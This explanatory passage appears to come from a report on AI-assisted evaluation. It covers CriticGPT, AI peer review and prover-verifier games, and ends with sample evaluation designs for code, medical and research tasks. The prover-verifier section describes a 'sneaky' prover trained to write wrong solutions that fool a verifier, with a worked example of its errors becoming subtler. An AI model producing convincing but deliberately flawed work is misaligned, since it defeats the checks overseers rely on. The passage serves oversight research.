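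The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second reviewer who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers lowered "flawless" ratings by that much only 6% of the time. The comparison doesn't separate two effects: CriticGPT selected suspicious answers, and its critiques pointed reviewers to possible problems. Some reviewers may also have believed a problem that CriticGPT invented. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether training on the corrected ratings produced a better model.

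Later tests on longer work gave mixed results. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI models on 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The models found the first set so easily that the researchers had to make subtler ones, partly by deleting important information. Using several models makes sense because different models caught surprisingly different errors. If two models each find half the errors and their misses are independent, together they find three-quarters. But their false alarms also add up, and the study didn't count those.

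In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), AI review systems struggled to find contradictions inserted into papers, even though people judged that 34% of a sample of these insertions didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences. An AI critic's failure to find contradictions in a report is therefore weak evidence that the report has none.

People may also fail to act on an error they notice. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts review an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, after planting errors in some of the assessments. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. But they revised their own ratings almost as often after seeing a correct assessment (17%) as after seeing a faulty one (21%). An evaluation should therefore require whoever scores an answer to first accept or reject each objection to it and give a reason.

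### Training models to write checkable solutions

Critiques help a judge assess an answer that already exists. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead trained the model to write answers that were easier to check. A large model, the prover, solved school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, judged its solutions.

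In each round, the verifier first learned to separate correct solutions from wrong ones. The prover was then trained in two roles. It was rewarded in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that did so. These wrong solutions were used to train the next verifier, so tricks that worked in one round were less likely to work in the next.

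OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) uses a word problem to illustrate how the sneaky solutions changed. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, the sneaky prover gave 5 × 9 as 36. In the third, it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya and correctly calculated from there that her father was 75, so a reader could find the error only by comparing the solution with the question.

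Kirchner and colleagues gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for correct final answers, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and hard to follow, and people made nearly twice as many errors judging them. Prover-verifier training produced about half the gain in accuracy, but people could still judge the solutions as well as before training. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracies of about 60% with this method and 80% with the reward for correctness alone.

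The method needs problems with known answers. Training became unstable with a very small verifier, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, people's ability to judge its solutions did not improve significantly, although that part of the human study had design flaws.

Kim and Lee repeated the approach with small open models and found a larger loss. Training for correctness raised accuracy from 9.6% to 57.0%, but prover-verifier training raised it to only 22.3%. They suggest that their prover might have done better if it could reason before writing its solution. They then trained a second model to rewrite the accurate model's solutions in a form that the verifier could check. It kept the original answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy was still 56.9%. They didn't test whether people found the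 rewritten solutions easier to judge, so the evidence that people benefit still comes from the original study.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) found a similar tension in more recent models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, they gave weaker models part of the written reasoning from 12 open models and recorded how often the weaker models reached the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less, with a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, ranked 11th for helpfulness. Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the next most accurate, ranked first, so an accurate model's reasoning can still be useful to a weaker one.

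### Choosing a design for three tasks

Suppose a model has to repair a function that should open files only in "/safedir". The evaluator should start with tests that require the function to open "/safedir/notes.txt" and refuse both "/safedir2/notes.txt" and a link inside the folder that leads outside it. An engineer who hasn't seen the submissions should check that the tests demand only what the task description asks for. A fix that fails any valid test gets no credit, however readable it is. An AI critic can then look for security problems in the fixes that pass, and a maintainer can check its objections and score how easy the code is to maintain. The maintainer reviews only fixes that pass the tests, but if the engineer misses a faulty test, it could reject a correct fix.

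To evaluate answers to the message "My baby has a fever", a physician should first list what a safe answer has to do. It should ask the baby's age, because fever in a very young baby needs prompt medical attention, and clearly describe the signs that call for urgent care. An answer that omits or buries any of this, or recommends something dangerous, should fail. Only answers that pass should earn points for home-care advice and clear explanations, and harmless extra advice should earn nothing. An AI judge can apply these criteria to thousands of answers if clinicians regularly check a sample of both passes and failures. Before relying on the judge, the evaluator should delete the urgent-care advice from some good answers and check that the judge fails them.

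A research report may make 100 factual claims but have a conclusion that depends on only 12 of them. If one of those 12 is wrong, a random check of ten claims has only a 10% chance of including it. An expert should therefore identify the 12 and check them all against the original sources, along with a small random sample of the rest. Two AI critics from different companies can look for contradictions and missing evidence, and the expert should accept or reject each objection in writing. A different judge can score the writing without seeing the correctness score. The full check may take several hours per report, so an evaluator with many reports could use the critics to decide which to check first. Some reports without objections should still get the full check, because both critics may have missed the same error.
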